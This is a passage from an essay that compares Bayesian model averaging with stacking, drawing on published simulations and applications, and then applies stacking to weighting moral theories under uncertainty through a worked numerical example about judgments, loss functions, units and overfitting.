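Yao and colleagues' simplest experiment uses data from a bell curve with centre 3.4 and variance 1, written N(3.4, 1). The candidates are the eight curves N(1, 1), N(2, 1), up to N(8, 1). They have no parameters to estimate, so leaving an observation out doesn't change their predictions, and only the weights have to be chosen.

As the data accumulate, BMA puts all its weight on N(3, 1). That model's divergence from the truth is 0.4²/2 = 0.08, compared with 0.6²/2 = 0.18 for N(4, 1), so the log odds in its favor grow by 0.1 per observation on average. After 200 observations, the odds are typically hundreds of millions to one.

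Stacking produces a mixture. The ideal weights, calculated directly, are about 0.62 on N(3, 1) and 0.38 on N(4, 1), with zero on the other six. This mixture reduces the divergence from 0.08 to about 0.01. The gain is modest, since the mixture gives a typical new observation only about 7% more probability than N(3, 1) does.

Yao and colleagues repeated the simulation 500 times, with samples of 3 to 200 observations, and tested the results on 200 fresh observations each time. Stacking had a better log score than BMA except in extremely small samples. In a comment on the paper, Clarke asks whether the log score is a fair test of a method that maximises the log score. The worry is reasonable, but here stacking also beat BMA on squared error.

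The squared-error version of stacking matches only the average of the distribution. Weights of 0.6 on N(3, 1) and 0.4 on N(4, 1) give an average of 3.4, but so do weights of about 0.66 on N(1, 1) and 0.34 on N(8, 1). The second mixture hardly ever produces a value near 3.4, yet the squared-error version scores the two mixtures equally. In the simulation, it produced a broad, lumpy distribution with a good average.

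### Copies of the same model

Yao and colleagues fixed the sample at 15 observations and added more and more copies of N(4, 1) to the list. BMA got worse, while stacking stayed essentially the same.

BMA gives every entry on the list an equal prior here, so each copy increases the total prior on N(4, 1). If the 15 observations average exactly 3.4, the odds for N(3, 1) against a single N(4, 1) are about 4.5 to 1. With five copies, N(4, 1) has more than half the total weight, although there is no new evidence. Stacking is unaffected because a copy makes no new mixture possible. Dividing the weight differently among the copies does not change the prediction.

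Users of BMA can correct for this by giving similar models smaller priors, and Yao and colleagues mention methods that do so, but the user must first notice the similarity. A philosopher who lists ten slightly different versions of utilitarianism and one version of contractualism and gives all eleven equal credence makes the same mistake.

### Truths that no mixture can reach

Even the best mixture of the eight curves is wider than N(3.4, 1), with a variance of about 1.24 instead of 1, because mixing two curves with different centres increases the variance.

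In a more drastic example, Clyde moves the true distribution to N(42, 1) and keeps the same eight candidates. BMA puts all its weight on N(8, 1), which is centred 34 units too low. Stacking can do no better, and does worse if it leaves any weight on the other seven. In reply, Yao and colleagues agree that stacking is limited to the best mixture of the candidate models.

The rule that the weights must add up to 1 can also prevent stacking from finding the true formula. In the taxi example, weights of 0.444 on the flat fare and 0.6 on the proportional fare would reproduce that formula exactly, but they add up to 1.044. Le and Clarke give a worse case, adapted from Clyde. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two unrelated parts of equal size, and each of two models captures a different one. Weights of 1 and 1 would be correct, but stacking with weights that add up to 1 gives each model 0.5, so the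 combined prediction is half as large as it should be.

Le and Clarke therefore prefer to drop the rule and allow negative weights. Without constraints, the stacking error depends only on which predictions one can build by adding and subtracting multiples of the models, so two quite different lists of models can be equally good. But unconstrained weights can overfit more easily when data are scarce, and they can't be used for mixtures of distributions, whose probabilities have to add up to 1.

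### Regressions with the truth off and on the list

Yao and colleagues borrowed their next experiment from Breiman. An outcome depends weakly on 15 variables, and the forecaster has between 5 and 200 observations. In the first version, each of 15 candidate models uses only one variable, so all are false. Stacking had the best log score on fresh data, even in small samples. BMA did better than picking a single model, but that advantage disappeared as its weight concentrated on one candidate.

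In the second version, the first model uses one variable, the next uses two, and so on, so the fifteenth is correct. BMA did badly at the sample sizes tested, even though it should do well when the correct model is on the list. In large samples, most of the seven methods in the comparison put all their weight on the correct model, but BMA did not. Yao and colleagues blame the priors on the models' coefficients. BMA is optimal on average over coefficients drawn from those priors, but that doesn't guarantee good results for the particular coefficients in a given problem.

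In the second version, stacking was unstable in extremely small samples. Scores from left-out observations vary a lot when there are few observations, and the shortcut that replaces refitting worked poorly with fewer than about five observations per parameter. Yao and colleagues left this problem for later work.

In a test with three one-variable models and at most 50 observations, estimating the weights and the models' parameters together, as parts of one large model, did worse than stacking and took about 30 times as long. The large model was too complex to fit well with so little data.

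### Good scores from bad curves

In another published comment, Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide tried stacking on the flat-line problem, where ordinary Bayesian model averaging (BMA) had failed. With 50 observations and 30 candidate models, stacking produced a less wiggly curve than BMA but still overfitted. Stacking matched tempered Bayesian averaging at around 80 observations, and BMA did so at about 120.

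As before, a mixture of bad curves could get a good log score despite a poor average line, so someone who stacks by log score and then uses only the average may predict badly. This experiment is weaker evidence than the simulations above, because stacking was so unstable at this sample size that Grünwald and de Heide discarded the many runs that failed the software's checks. They acknowledge that this may have introduced bias.

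They also suspect that stacking has a weakness when one of the candidate models is correct. If a larger candidate contains the correct model, stacking may keep some weight on the larger one no matter how much data arrives.

### Disaster losses in thirty counties

Bhide and colleagues provide a less favourable test. They had a language model write candidate models of county losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. For each hazard, they started with 250 candidate programs, discarded those that didn't run, fitted the rest to 20 counties and tested the mixtures on another 10.

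| Task | Largest BMA weight | Main stacking weights | BMA score | Stacking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Higher scores are better. BMA concentrated its weight on one model in every task, as the theory predicts. Stacking spread its weight over two or three models, but its predictions were no better overall. They were slightly worse than BMA's on hurricanes, slightly better on wildfires and equal on floods.

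Bhide and colleagues still prefer the spread-out weights because they think these better represent the uncertainty about which model to use. That is hard to accept on this evidence. For floods, moving 41% of the weight to a second model left the score unchanged to three decimal places, probably because the two models make nearly the same predictions. If so, stacking could divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily, as with the copies of N(4, 1), and we can infer little about uncertainty from the split.

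The flood scores are also very low. Probably at least one test county had losses to which every heavily weighted model gave a very low probability. If so, the flood case is closer to Clyde's example than to the taxi rides. Programs written by one language model from one description may well share their mistakes, so combining them would cancel few errors.

The test had only twenty counties for choosing among so many models and ten for detecting a small improvement. Bhide and colleagues also used a lower bound instead of the exact left-out scores. Their penalty for departing from BMA's weights can't have mattered much for hurricanes, where stacking gave almost no weight to the model that BMA weighted most heavily. So the collapse of BMA's weights doesn't by itself show that its predictions are poor. That depends on what the models with little BMA weight would have added.

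### Weights that change from case to case

In *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021), Yao, Pirš and colleagues prove a result about models that are well separated, meaning that in nearly every case one model gives the outcome a much higher probability than the others do. Weighting each model by the share of cases in which it predicts best then gives nearly the best possible score. A weight of 0.6 would mean that the model predicts best in roughly 60% of cases.

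An example shows why such a mixture does well. Suppose each of two models predicts better in half the cases, and the better one always gives the outcome 20 times the probability that the other does. A single model falls short of the better model's log score by log 20, or about 3, in half the cases, for an average of 1.5. An equal mixture always gives the outcome at least half the better model's probability, so it never falls short by more than log 2, or about 0.69.

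When models are close together, a model's stacking weight can differ from the share of observations it predicts best. Among the eight bell curves, N(2, 1) gives the highest probability to about 16% of observations from N(3.4, 1), but its ideal stacking weight is 0. It beats the other curves on those observations by too little to make up for its worse predictions on the rest.

If different models predict best in different cases, fixed weights are a compromise. Yao, Pirš and colleagues give an example in which an event's true probability is $x$, and $x$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One model always predicts 0.5 and another predicts $\sqrt{x}$. The second has the better average log score (−0.58 versus −0.69), but the first is better whenever $x$ is between 0.25 and 0.67. A forecaster who can observe $x$ should rely more on the first model in that range.

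Their method therefore replaces $w_k$ with a function $w_k(x)$. The obvious way to estimate it is to stack separately within each group of cases, but small groups then get wild weights. In the extreme, with one observation per group, all the weight goes to whichever model happened to fit that observation best. Hierarchical stacking pulls each group's weights towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the group has few observations. For groups $j$ and models $k$, it sets

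$$w_{jk}=\frac{e^{\alpha_{jk}}}{\sum_{l}e^{\alpha_{jl}}},\qquad \alpha_{jk}\sim\text{normal}(\mu_k,\sigma_k)$$

The exponentials keep the weights positive and make them add up to 1 in each group (one model's $\alpha$ stays at 0 as a reference point). The data help determine $\sigma_k$, which controls how far the groups may differ. If it is close to 0, every group gets the same weights, as in ordinary stacking. If it is very large, each group's weights are estimated separately.

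One test of hierarchical stacking used a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells contained arsenic. The task was to predict which households would be willing to switch to a neighbour's well. One of the five models fitted badly at high arsenic levels, and hierarchical stacking gave it less weight there. Over 50 random splits of the data, with 2,000 households for fitting and 1,020 for testing, hierarchical stacking had the best average log score, the most accurate probabilities and the best results on the cases that each method predicted worst. Unrestricted local weights were nearly all 0 or 1, and produced the least accurate probabilities of the four methods, worse even than picking a single model.

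The other large test used polls from the 2016 US presidential election, with eight forecasting models and separate weights for each state. Hierarchical stacking predicted the following week's polls best, followed by ordinary stacking, unrestricted local weights and the best single model. Its lead was largest early in the year, when polls were scarce. By election day the models shared so much data that their forecasts were nearly the same, so the method of combining them made little difference.

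## Applying stacking to moral theories

To stack taxi models, the visitor needed past fares, predictions of those fares, and a way to score the errors. Maya needs a moral counterpart for each. She can use her judgments about particular acts in place of the fares, though whether they should play that role is a separate question. Her theories' scores for the same acts replace the predictions. She also has to choose a *loss*, a rule for how bad it is when the combined score misses a judgment by a given amount. The calculations below adapt the statisticians' method and use invented numbers.

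### Maya's best weight

In Maya's example, the welfare theory scores an act at its welfare gain $x$, the constraint theory scores it at minus its constraint violation $z$, and the truth is $0.6x-0.4z$. Neither theory has parameters to estimate, so she only has to fit the weight. If $w$ is the weight on the welfare theory, the stacked score misses the truth by

$$wx-(1-w)z-(0.6x-0.4z)=(w-0.6)(x+z)$$

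The average of $(x+z)^2$ is 2, so the expected squared error on a new judgment is

$$1+2(w-0.6)^2$$

The 1 comes from noise in her judgments, which no weight can remove. The rest is misfit, which is zero at $w=0.6$. With that weight, the act with $x=1$ and $z=2$ scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so Maya correctly rejects it.

She has to estimate the weight from noisy judgments, and the standard error of her estimate after $n$ judgments is about $1/\sqrt{2n}$. She will wrongly accept the act if her estimate is above 2/3.

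| Judgments | Standard error of the weight | Chance of accepting the act with stacking | Chance with MEC and Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 34% | 69% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 25% | 82% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 9% | 97% |

More judgments improve the results of stacking but worsen those of Bayesian updating. At first, though, Maya would do even better by giving the theories equal weight. Equal weights have a misfit of 0.02, while errors in the fitted weight add about $1/n$ to the misfit of stacking, so stacking does better only after about 50 judgments. Equal weights do well here because 0.5 happens to be close to the right weight, 0.6. If the right weight were 0.9, their misfit would be 0.32, and stacking would do better after a handful of judgments.

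### A consideration missing from both theories

Now suppose that fairness matters too. Let $v$ measure how fairly an act treats people, with the same spread as $x$ and $z$ and no correlation with either, and let the true choiceworthiness be $0.6x-0.4z+0.5v$. The best weight is still 0.6, but the misfit is now 0.25, and collecting more judgments will not reduce it. An act with $x=1$, $z=1$ and $v=-1$ gets a stacked score of 0.2, but its true choiceworthiness is −0.3. Stacking gives the wrong verdict on about 19% of acts.

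The problem is worse if fairness is correlated with something on the list. If $v$ has a correlation of 0.5 with welfare, the best weight on the welfare theory rises to 0.725, because welfare is then a partial proxy for fairness. This improves the scores while the correlation lasts. But an act with $x=1$, $z=2$ and no fairness at stake now scores 0.725 − 0.55 = 0.175, so Maya accepts the act that she was right to reject before.

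She may notice this, because her stacked scores will be too high for unfair acts and too low for fair ones. But she has to look at those errors and work out for herself that the missing consideration is fairness, because stacking doesn't identify it.

### Theories that give verdicts or rankings

Many theories don't give scores. Suppose the constraint theory only classifies acts as forbidden, if $z$ is above 0, or permitted. Stacking can still fit one value for each category, and the best values are −0.32 for forbidden acts and +0.32 for permitted ones. The act with $x=1$ and $z=2$ then scores 0.6 − 0.32 = 0.28, and Maya wrongly accepts it. The fitted value is too mild for this serious violation because the theory puts it in the same category as trivial ones.

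For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule from voting theory, which scores an option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* objects that these scores add claims the theory doesn't make. Consider three options: giving \$5,000 to a malaria charity, giving \$4,999, and bombing a school. Borda scores put the same gap between the two donations as between the smaller donation and the bombing. The paper suggests that no credible theory provides only a ranking, and proposes giving an option a range of values where a theory is vague, just as Chile's latitude is a range rather than a single number.

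Stacking can also estimate the gaps between the ranks from the judgments. Maya's judgments would put a tiny gap between the two donations and an enormous one between the bombing and the option ranked just above it. But then Maya herself is supplying the information about the size of the gaps, and each gap is one more number to estimate from the same few cases.

Maya can also record only whether each act seems acceptable, instead of giving it a number. She can then assume that better acts are more likely to seem acceptable, and choose the coefficients that make her answers most probable. Psychologists have done something similar with the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) infers from players' choices how much weight each player puts on features such as being young, old or a doctor. *Using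 Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) uses the game's roughly forty million decisions to model how people trade off consequences against rules. Both papers aim to describe how people judge, and the 2018 model weights features of the people at risk instead of whole moral theories.

### How bad is a large error?

Maya's choice of loss matters when no single weight fits all her judgments. If one weight did fit them all, and the judgments were free of noise, any sensible loss would lead her to that weight.

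Suppose she has 95 everyday cases in which $x+z=1$ and the right weight on the welfare theory is 0.8. She also has 5 grave cases in which $x+z=10$ and the right weight is 0.2, because constraints matter more when lives are at stake. The error from using a weight of $w$ is then $|w-0.8|$ in each everyday case and $10\,|w-0.2|$ in each grave case.

| Loss | Best weight | Error in each everyday case | Error in each grave case |
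|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.80 | 0 | 6 |
| Squared error | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

One miss of 6 is as bad as six misses of 1 under absolute error, and as bad as thirty-six under squared error. So to choose a loss, Maya has to decide how many small moral mistakes are as bad as one atrocity, and her theories may well disagree about that. She may also think it worse to approve a wrong act than to forbid a right one, in which case she would need a loss that penalizes wrongful approval more.

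She could instead count only wrong choices, and measure each by the choiceworthiness she gives up. This ignores errors that don't affect what she does, which seems right for someone who wants to act well. It isn't neutral either, since it treats giving up 6 once as no worse than giving up 1 six times. She can fit the weights under several losses and see whether the verdict on the act she is considering changes. If it doesn't, she can leave open which loss is right.

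### Units

Suppose the welfare theory is rescaled to score acts as $10x$ instead of $x$. It still ranks every act and every gamble as before. But if Maya uses MEC with credences fixed at 0.6 and 0.4, the act with $x=1$ and $z=2$ now scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 instead of −0.2, so she would accept it because of a change of units.

With stacking, the coefficient on the welfare theory drops from 0.6 to 0.06, the one on the constraint theory stays at 0.4, and every verdict stays the same. This works only if the coefficients don't have to add up to 1. If they do, the best coefficient on the rewritten welfare theory is about 0.065, which leaves 0.935 for the constraint theory and a misfit of 0.29. A moral version of stacking should therefore let the coefficients add up to any total, although it can still forbid negative ones.

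As Hänni and Popper pointed out, changing a theory's scale can have the same effect as changing its credence. MEC requires both numbers, although only their product affects a choice. Stacking estimates the product directly, so Maya doesn't need an intertheoretic comparison. She does need a numerical target, such as judgments that one act is about twice as bad as another, or enough yes-or-no judgments to work out the strengths. The target's unit doesn't matter, because doubling all its values doubles both coefficients.

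Fitting to a target also limits the influence of the high-stakes theories that worry Szabo and colleagues. If a theory assigns an act a value of 9,999 and Maya judges it to be worth about 0, even a coefficient of 0.01 produces an error of about 100, so the fitted coefficient will be close to zero. Fitting doesn't limit a theory that assigns huge numbers only to acts she has never judged.

### Giving every theory an equal say

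For theories that nobody can compare, MacAskill and colleagues recommend *variance voting*. This method divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, and then averages the results, weighted by credence. They argue that this gives theories with equal credence equal influence. It would also undo the change of units, because the standard deviation of $10x$ is ten times that of $x$.

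Variance voting and stacking can give different results when less is at stake according to one theory than another. Suppose constraint violations are mostly trivial in Maya's life, so that $z$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. Variance voting then multiplies the constraint theory's scores by ten, and with equal credences an act scores $0.5x-5z$. An act with $x=1$ and $z=0.2$ gets −0.5, although its true choiceworthiness is 0.52. With enough judgments, stacking would score the act correctly.

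MacAskill and colleagues could fairly reply that, if two theories are incomparable, there is no fact about which has less at stake. That is a good reason for variance voting when there is no target. They also tentatively prefer to calculate the spread over only the options in the current choice. If there are just two options, the gap between them is then the same size on every theory, so when two theories disagree, the one with more credence always wins. Harry would therefore order the meat again if his theories were incomparable.

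Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes allotting each theory the same number of points, divided among the options in proportion to its scores. This is meant to give theories equal influence while keeping some sensitivity to stakes, but the result depends on where each theory's zero is set. If a theory scores two options at 10 and 0, the better option gets all of its 100 points. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change how the theory compares the options, but the split becomes 67 to 33.

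### Five versions of utilitarianism

Suppose Maya lists the welfare theory five times, in versions that agree about all her cases, and the constraint theory once. If she gives all six entries equal credence, welfare gets 5/6 of the total and the act with $x=1$ and $z=2$ scores 0.83 − 0.33 = 0.5. With stacking, the five versions share a total weight of 0.6, and the score is still −0.2.

Splitting a moral theory into several versions can change what some decision rules recommend, but it doesn't affect maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) if the decision-maker divides her old credence among the versions. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival theory. If she realises that her utilitarianism covers two slightly different theories and gives each a credence of 0.3, she now has the most credence in the rival, and the recommendation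 of My Favourite Theory reverses.

Real versions of utilitarianism differ from each other, so they cause a milder problem for stacking than exact copies would. If two versions disagree in only a few of Maya's cases, those cases determine how stacking divides the weight between them, and noise in a single judgment could shift most of it from one version to the other. This shift would hardly change her verdicts where the versions agree, but she shouldn't treat a version's larger weight as strong evidence that it is better.

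### Three theories as language models

The closest thing to a working example is in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023). They trained the language model DeBERTa separately on three sets of moral examples to produce a utilitarian model, a deontological (duty-based) model and a virtue-ethics model. The virtue model chooses from a list of 695 character traits the one that best fits an act, and scores the act by how positive the word for that trait is.

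To combine the models, the researchers divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across the available options, then added them up, giving each model equal credence. They chose equal credences because about a third of philosophers in a survey favoured each theory. They then compared the results with ordinary people's judgments about short descriptions of acts.

| Model | Agreement with commonsense judgments |
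|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Deontology | 71.5% |
| Utilitarianism | 76.5% |
| Virtue ethics | 77.1% |
| All three combined by MEC | 82.3% |

The combination beat the best single model by about five percentage points, as one would expect if the models make different mistakes. But this isn't stacking, because the commonsense judgments didn't determine the weights, although 1,000 training examples of these judgments did set the utilitarian model's cut-off between acceptable and wrong. A stacked version would fit the three weights to some of the judgments and test them on the others. Nobody has reported how much this would improve accuracy, and the gain might be small because the three models are similarly accurate.

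Three doctoral students in philosophy also rated the output on 16 pairs of acts. They agreed with the combined model on 14 pairs and with Delphi, an earlier model trained directly on commonsense judgments, on 13, but a difference of one pair means very little.

It is also doubtful that the three models represent the three theories. Crowdworkers without training in ethics wrote the examples, and the utilitarianism examples covered only the well-being of the person described, not of everyone affected. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they didn't test any moral dilemmas, where the theories would disagree most.

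They don't want perfect agreement with common sense either, since a moral theory is partly meant to correct it. Takeshita's doctoral thesis, *Implementation of Commonsense Morality in Artificial Intelligence and Its Critical Evaluation* (2025), includes the experiment as a chapter and goes further, arguing that commonsense morality is vague and may be wrong, especially about animals. Takeshita also admits that the experiment relied on commonsense morality to some extent.

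### Explanations

The three students found neither model useful for experts, and two of them found neither useful for anyone else, because the models' outputs come without reasons. The same complaint applies to stacking. If Maya's friend asks why she broke her promise, "the welfare theory has a weight of 0.6" is a poor answer.

She can also say which consideration decided the matter and by how much. For the act with $x=1$ and $z=2$, the stacked score consists of 0.6 for the good it would do and −0.8 for the violation. But she can't say why a violation should count for that much. A utilitarian can answer that kind of question, but the answer is false if utilitarianism is false.

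Stacking can help in the search for a better explanation. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) suggests finding out which model works for which part of the data, so that averaging becomes a step towards improving the models. Maya's unexplained misses on unfair acts would be a clue to where the moral theories need improving.

### Is the mixture just another moral theory?

The formula $0.6x-0.4z$ looks like a moral theory itself. It is a form of pluralism, the view that there are several basic moral considerations. So it seems we could add it to the list of theories and ask how probable it is.

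This description is accurate in the example without fairness. The pluralist theory is true there, and stacking is a way to find its weights. Someone who already took that theory seriously could have put it on the list and used Bayes' rule. When fairness matters, the mixture is false and Maya knows it, so she can't give it a positive credence in the ordinary sense. She can still use it, just as the visitor can budget for taxi rides with a formula that is slightly off.

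MacAskill and colleagues face a similar question about MEC. In one of their cases, Susan must choose a medicine and is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. A third is slightly wrong on both, and they think she should choose it. In their view, she only has to decide which option is appropriate. One could say that she also accepts a new theory halfway between the two views, but they ask why she should accept a theory she knows to be false.

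Adding the mixture to the list also doesn't change the result of stacking. Any weighted average of $x$, $-z$ and $0.6x-0.4z$ is also a weighted average of $x$ and $-z$, so the best combination stays the same. MEC with equal credences would change, because the weight on welfare would rise from 0.5 with two theories to 0.53 with three.

### Different weights in different domains

Maya may find that constraints count for more in medicine than in her friendships. With only a few cases in each domain, she would do best to borrow the pooling from hierarchical stacking. In a simple version, if $\hat w_j$ is the weight fitted in domain $j$ with standard error $s_j$, $\bar w$ is the overall average, and $\sigma$ is how much the right weights typically vary between domains, she would use

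$$w_j=\bar w+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s_j^2}\,(\hat w_j-\bar w)$$

Suppose the average is 0.6, $\sigma$ is 0.2, and the estimate from her medical cases alone is 0.9. She should use about 0.69 if she has five medical cases and about 0.84 if she has fifty.

Weights can also vary smoothly. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) lets the weights on several models of stars depend on each star's measurements. In ethics, the weight on constraints might fall as the number of lives at stake rises. Many people hold a similar view about lying or breaking promises in an emergency.

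But varying the weights has a drawback. In *Accounting for Context*, the weights can differ even between the options in a single choice. A firefighting robot with credence in two versions of utilitarianism can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient.

| | Insulin: credence | Insulin: score | Patient: credence | Patient: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
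| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot saves the patient even though both theories favour the insulin. The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower one overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few applicants. The paper concludes that the robot's choice isn't necessarily a mistake.

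That seems too generous, because the result depends on where the zero is on each theory's scale. If we add 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, which doesn't change how it compares the rooms, the totals become 4 for the insulin and 3 for the patient. The problem disappears if the weights are the same for every option in a choice. Then, as long as no weight is negative, an option that every theory ranks lower can't get the highest total.

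The same thing can still happen over several choices, because Harsanyi's theorem requires the same weights throughout. Suppose Maya gives the welfare theory a weight of 0.8 among friends and 0.2 in medicine, and gives the constraint theory the remaining weight in each case.

| | Welfare theory | Constraint theory | Stacked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act among friends | +1 | −3 | 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 |
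| Act in medicine | −3 | +1 | −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2 |
| Both acts | −2 | −2 | +0.4 |

She performs both acts, although each theory implies that doing neither would be better. If one of the theories were true, doing both would be a mistake. But if her weights are right for each domain, both acts are good and the theories are wrong about the pair. Before performing such a pair of acts, she should check how many judgments she used to estimate the difference between the domains' weights. With five medical cases, the standard error of the weight is about 0.3, so a gap of 0.6 between the domains could easily be mostly noise.

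## Judgments about new cases as held-out data

Maya fitted her weight of 0.6 to judgments about particular acts. She can check it by collecting judgments about other acts, which played no part in building the theories or fitting the weights, and seeing how well the combination predicts them. The visitor could check the taxi formula in the same way on the next ride. Unlike the fare on a taxi meter, though, a moral judgment may be mistaken. Many of the best-known cases are also not held out, because philosophers had them in mind when they built their theories.

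### Intuitions as readings from an instrument

Beckstead treats moral philosophy as literally a form of curve fitting, in which intuitions are the data points and moral theories are the curves. Suppose a scientist has seven measurements and wants a curve that predicts new ones. A sixth-degree polynomial can pass exactly through all seven points, but it will usually predict badly because it fits the measurement errors as well as the quantity being measured. A straight line that narrowly misses most of the points will often predict better.

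Beckstead uses the term *error process* for anything that makes an observation differ from the true value, such as a faulty scale or, in ethics, a prejudice. The more error the scientist expects, the more they should rely on what they believed beforehand. If God dictated the measurements, they could reject any curve that missed a single one. If the scale showed "6" no matter what they put on it, they should ignore the scale.

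Whether errors share a cause matters more than how large they are. Beckstead illustrates this with two compasses. The first points north on average. Any reading may be off by as much as 90 degrees, but it is equally likely to err in either direction, and the errors are independent. Someone then takes a single reading from the first compass and sets the second so that it tends to point that way, with some random variation.

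Let $\sigma$ be the typical size of the random variation and $\tau$ the typical size of the error that all readings share. The average of $n$ readings then has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 40 degrees for both compasses. The first has no shared error, but the second has one of about 40 degrees because its setting came from a single reading of the first.

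| Readings | Typical error, first compass | Typical error, second compass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40° | 57° |
| 100 | 4° | 40° |
| 10,000 | 0.4° | 40° |

The second compass is better than nothing, but taking more than a few readings from it adds little. Beckstead applies this to counterexamples. Philosophers can easily write twenty variations on a case that counts against a theory. But the twenty verdicts may share one cause, like the intuitions about meat for dinner and meat as a late-night snack. If they do, they count for little more than a single failure. The same is true of held-out cases that resemble each other.

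Beckstead uses an example from mathematics to answer the objection that talk of instruments is out of place in ethics because ethics is not an empirical subject. In the example, students can't prove that every differentiable function is continuous, but they have a test for continuity that fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, they can run the test 100 times on one function and be nearly certain of the answer, but repeating the test is useless if it always fails on the same unknown type of function.

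There is good evidence that moral intuitions share errors. In an experiment Beckstead describes, people compared two programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees by providing clean water, one in a camp of 250,000 and the other in a camp of 11,000. People significantly preferred the programme for the smaller camp, apparently because it would save a larger proportion of its residents.

Suppose Maya adds a "proportion theory" to her list, on which what matters is the share of a group that an act saves. She fits the weights on judgments about some camps and tests them on judgments about others. The proportion theory will get a positive weight, and the combination will predict the new judgments better than before. If Beckstead is right that the preference for saving a larger share is a mistake, her predictions on the held-out cases will have improved because she adopted that mistake.

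Experts have shared errors too. Beckstead cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which philosophers' intuitions about standard cases depended on the order they read them in. Maya can easily deal with this error, though not with the preference for small camps, by shuffling the cases separately for each judge. The effects of order then vary from judge to judge and largely average out.

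### Theories that have already seen the cases

In Powers's account, a moral model takes the plain facts of a case and predicts what is right or wrong. Each data point pairs the facts of a case with the verdict people find intuitive. For example, the facts might be that a doctor could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, and the verdict that this would be wrong. Philosophers build a model that gives the verdicts they want, and revise it when a new case contradicts it. Powers thinks this habit risks overfitting and that ethicists have no agreed way to guard against it.

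Powers's main example is Kant, who held that we must always treat humanity, in every person, as an end and never merely as a means. This principle doesn't distinguish between men and women, yet Kant also defended the superiority of husbands over their wives. Powers doesn't claim to know how Kant reached this view, but she compares it to an ad hoc term added to an equation. People around Kant thought unequal marriages were fine, and the extra clause makes his theory fit their judgment.

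Held-out judgments wouldn't have exposed the problem. Powers points out that the theory with the extra clause also implies that unequal incomes and unequal standing in public life are acceptable. Those implications are morally wrong, but they probably matched what Kant's neighbours would have said about new cases, so the theory without the clause would have scored worse. Testing against held-out judgments can reveal a clause that fits only one odd verdict, but not one that fits a prejudice people apply consistently.

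The literature on runaway trolleys is closer to overfitting in the statistical sense. In the original case, a bystander can divert a trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most proposed principles about harming some people to save others had to fit the verdicts on both cases, and later on many more. Powers counts 25 cases under "trolley problem" in the index of a recent book by the philosopher Frances Kamm, many with variations. In Kamm's Tractor Case, a tractor is also heading for the five, and the person whom the diverted trolley hits will stop the tractor.

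Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, finds the same pattern in attempts to define knowledge. Each counterexample led to a longer definition, which then met a new counterexample. Williamson calls a method *error-fragile*, a term from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, if a single mistaken verdict can do lasting damage, such as making everyone abandon a true theory. Mistaken verdicts also go unnoticed when a theory is flexible enough to fit any verdict, because none of them looks suspicious.

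This history creates a problem for stacking that statisticians call *leakage*, in which information about the test cases gets into the models before the test. Suppose a philosopher knows Maya's judgments about twenty famous cases and adds an exception to the welfare theory for each one, so that it matches her scores exactly. In all other cases, the theory still scores acts by their welfare gain $x$. Maya adds this patched theory to her list and stacks, leaving out one famous case at a time.

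The patched theory predicts every left-out judgment perfectly, so it gets all the weight. On new acts it is identical to the welfare theory, with a misfit of 0.32, and Maya would use it to approve the act with $x=1$ and $z=2$, which she ought to reject. In the taxi example, leaving out a ride removed it from the notebook of past fares, so the notebook had no such advantage. Leaving a case out of Maya's calculation doesn't remove its influence on how moral philosophers developed the theory.

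Nobody holds a theory with twenty arbitrary exceptions, but leakage is a matter of degree and probably affects some theories much more than others. A principle that someone spent thirty years refining against trolley cases has an unfair advantage on those cases over classical utilitarianism, which predates them.

### How many cases it would take

Powers considers setting aside some cases to test moral models but doubts that this would work in ethics. It isn't clear how to choose the cases, or whether there are enough good ones to spare. It is also hard to tell when a moral model has failed. If the sky is clear, a forecast of clouds was obviously wrong, but it is much less obvious when one should divert a trolley.

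We can quantify the second doubt with the version of Maya's example in which the truth is $0.6x-0.4z$ and her judgments have a noise variance of 1. Suppose she wants the expected difference between two combinations' held-out scores to be twice its standard error. She then needs about 60 new judgments to show that a weight of 0.6 beats the welfare theory alone, and about 800 to show that it beats equal weights, because weights of 0.5 and 0.6 usually give similar predictions.

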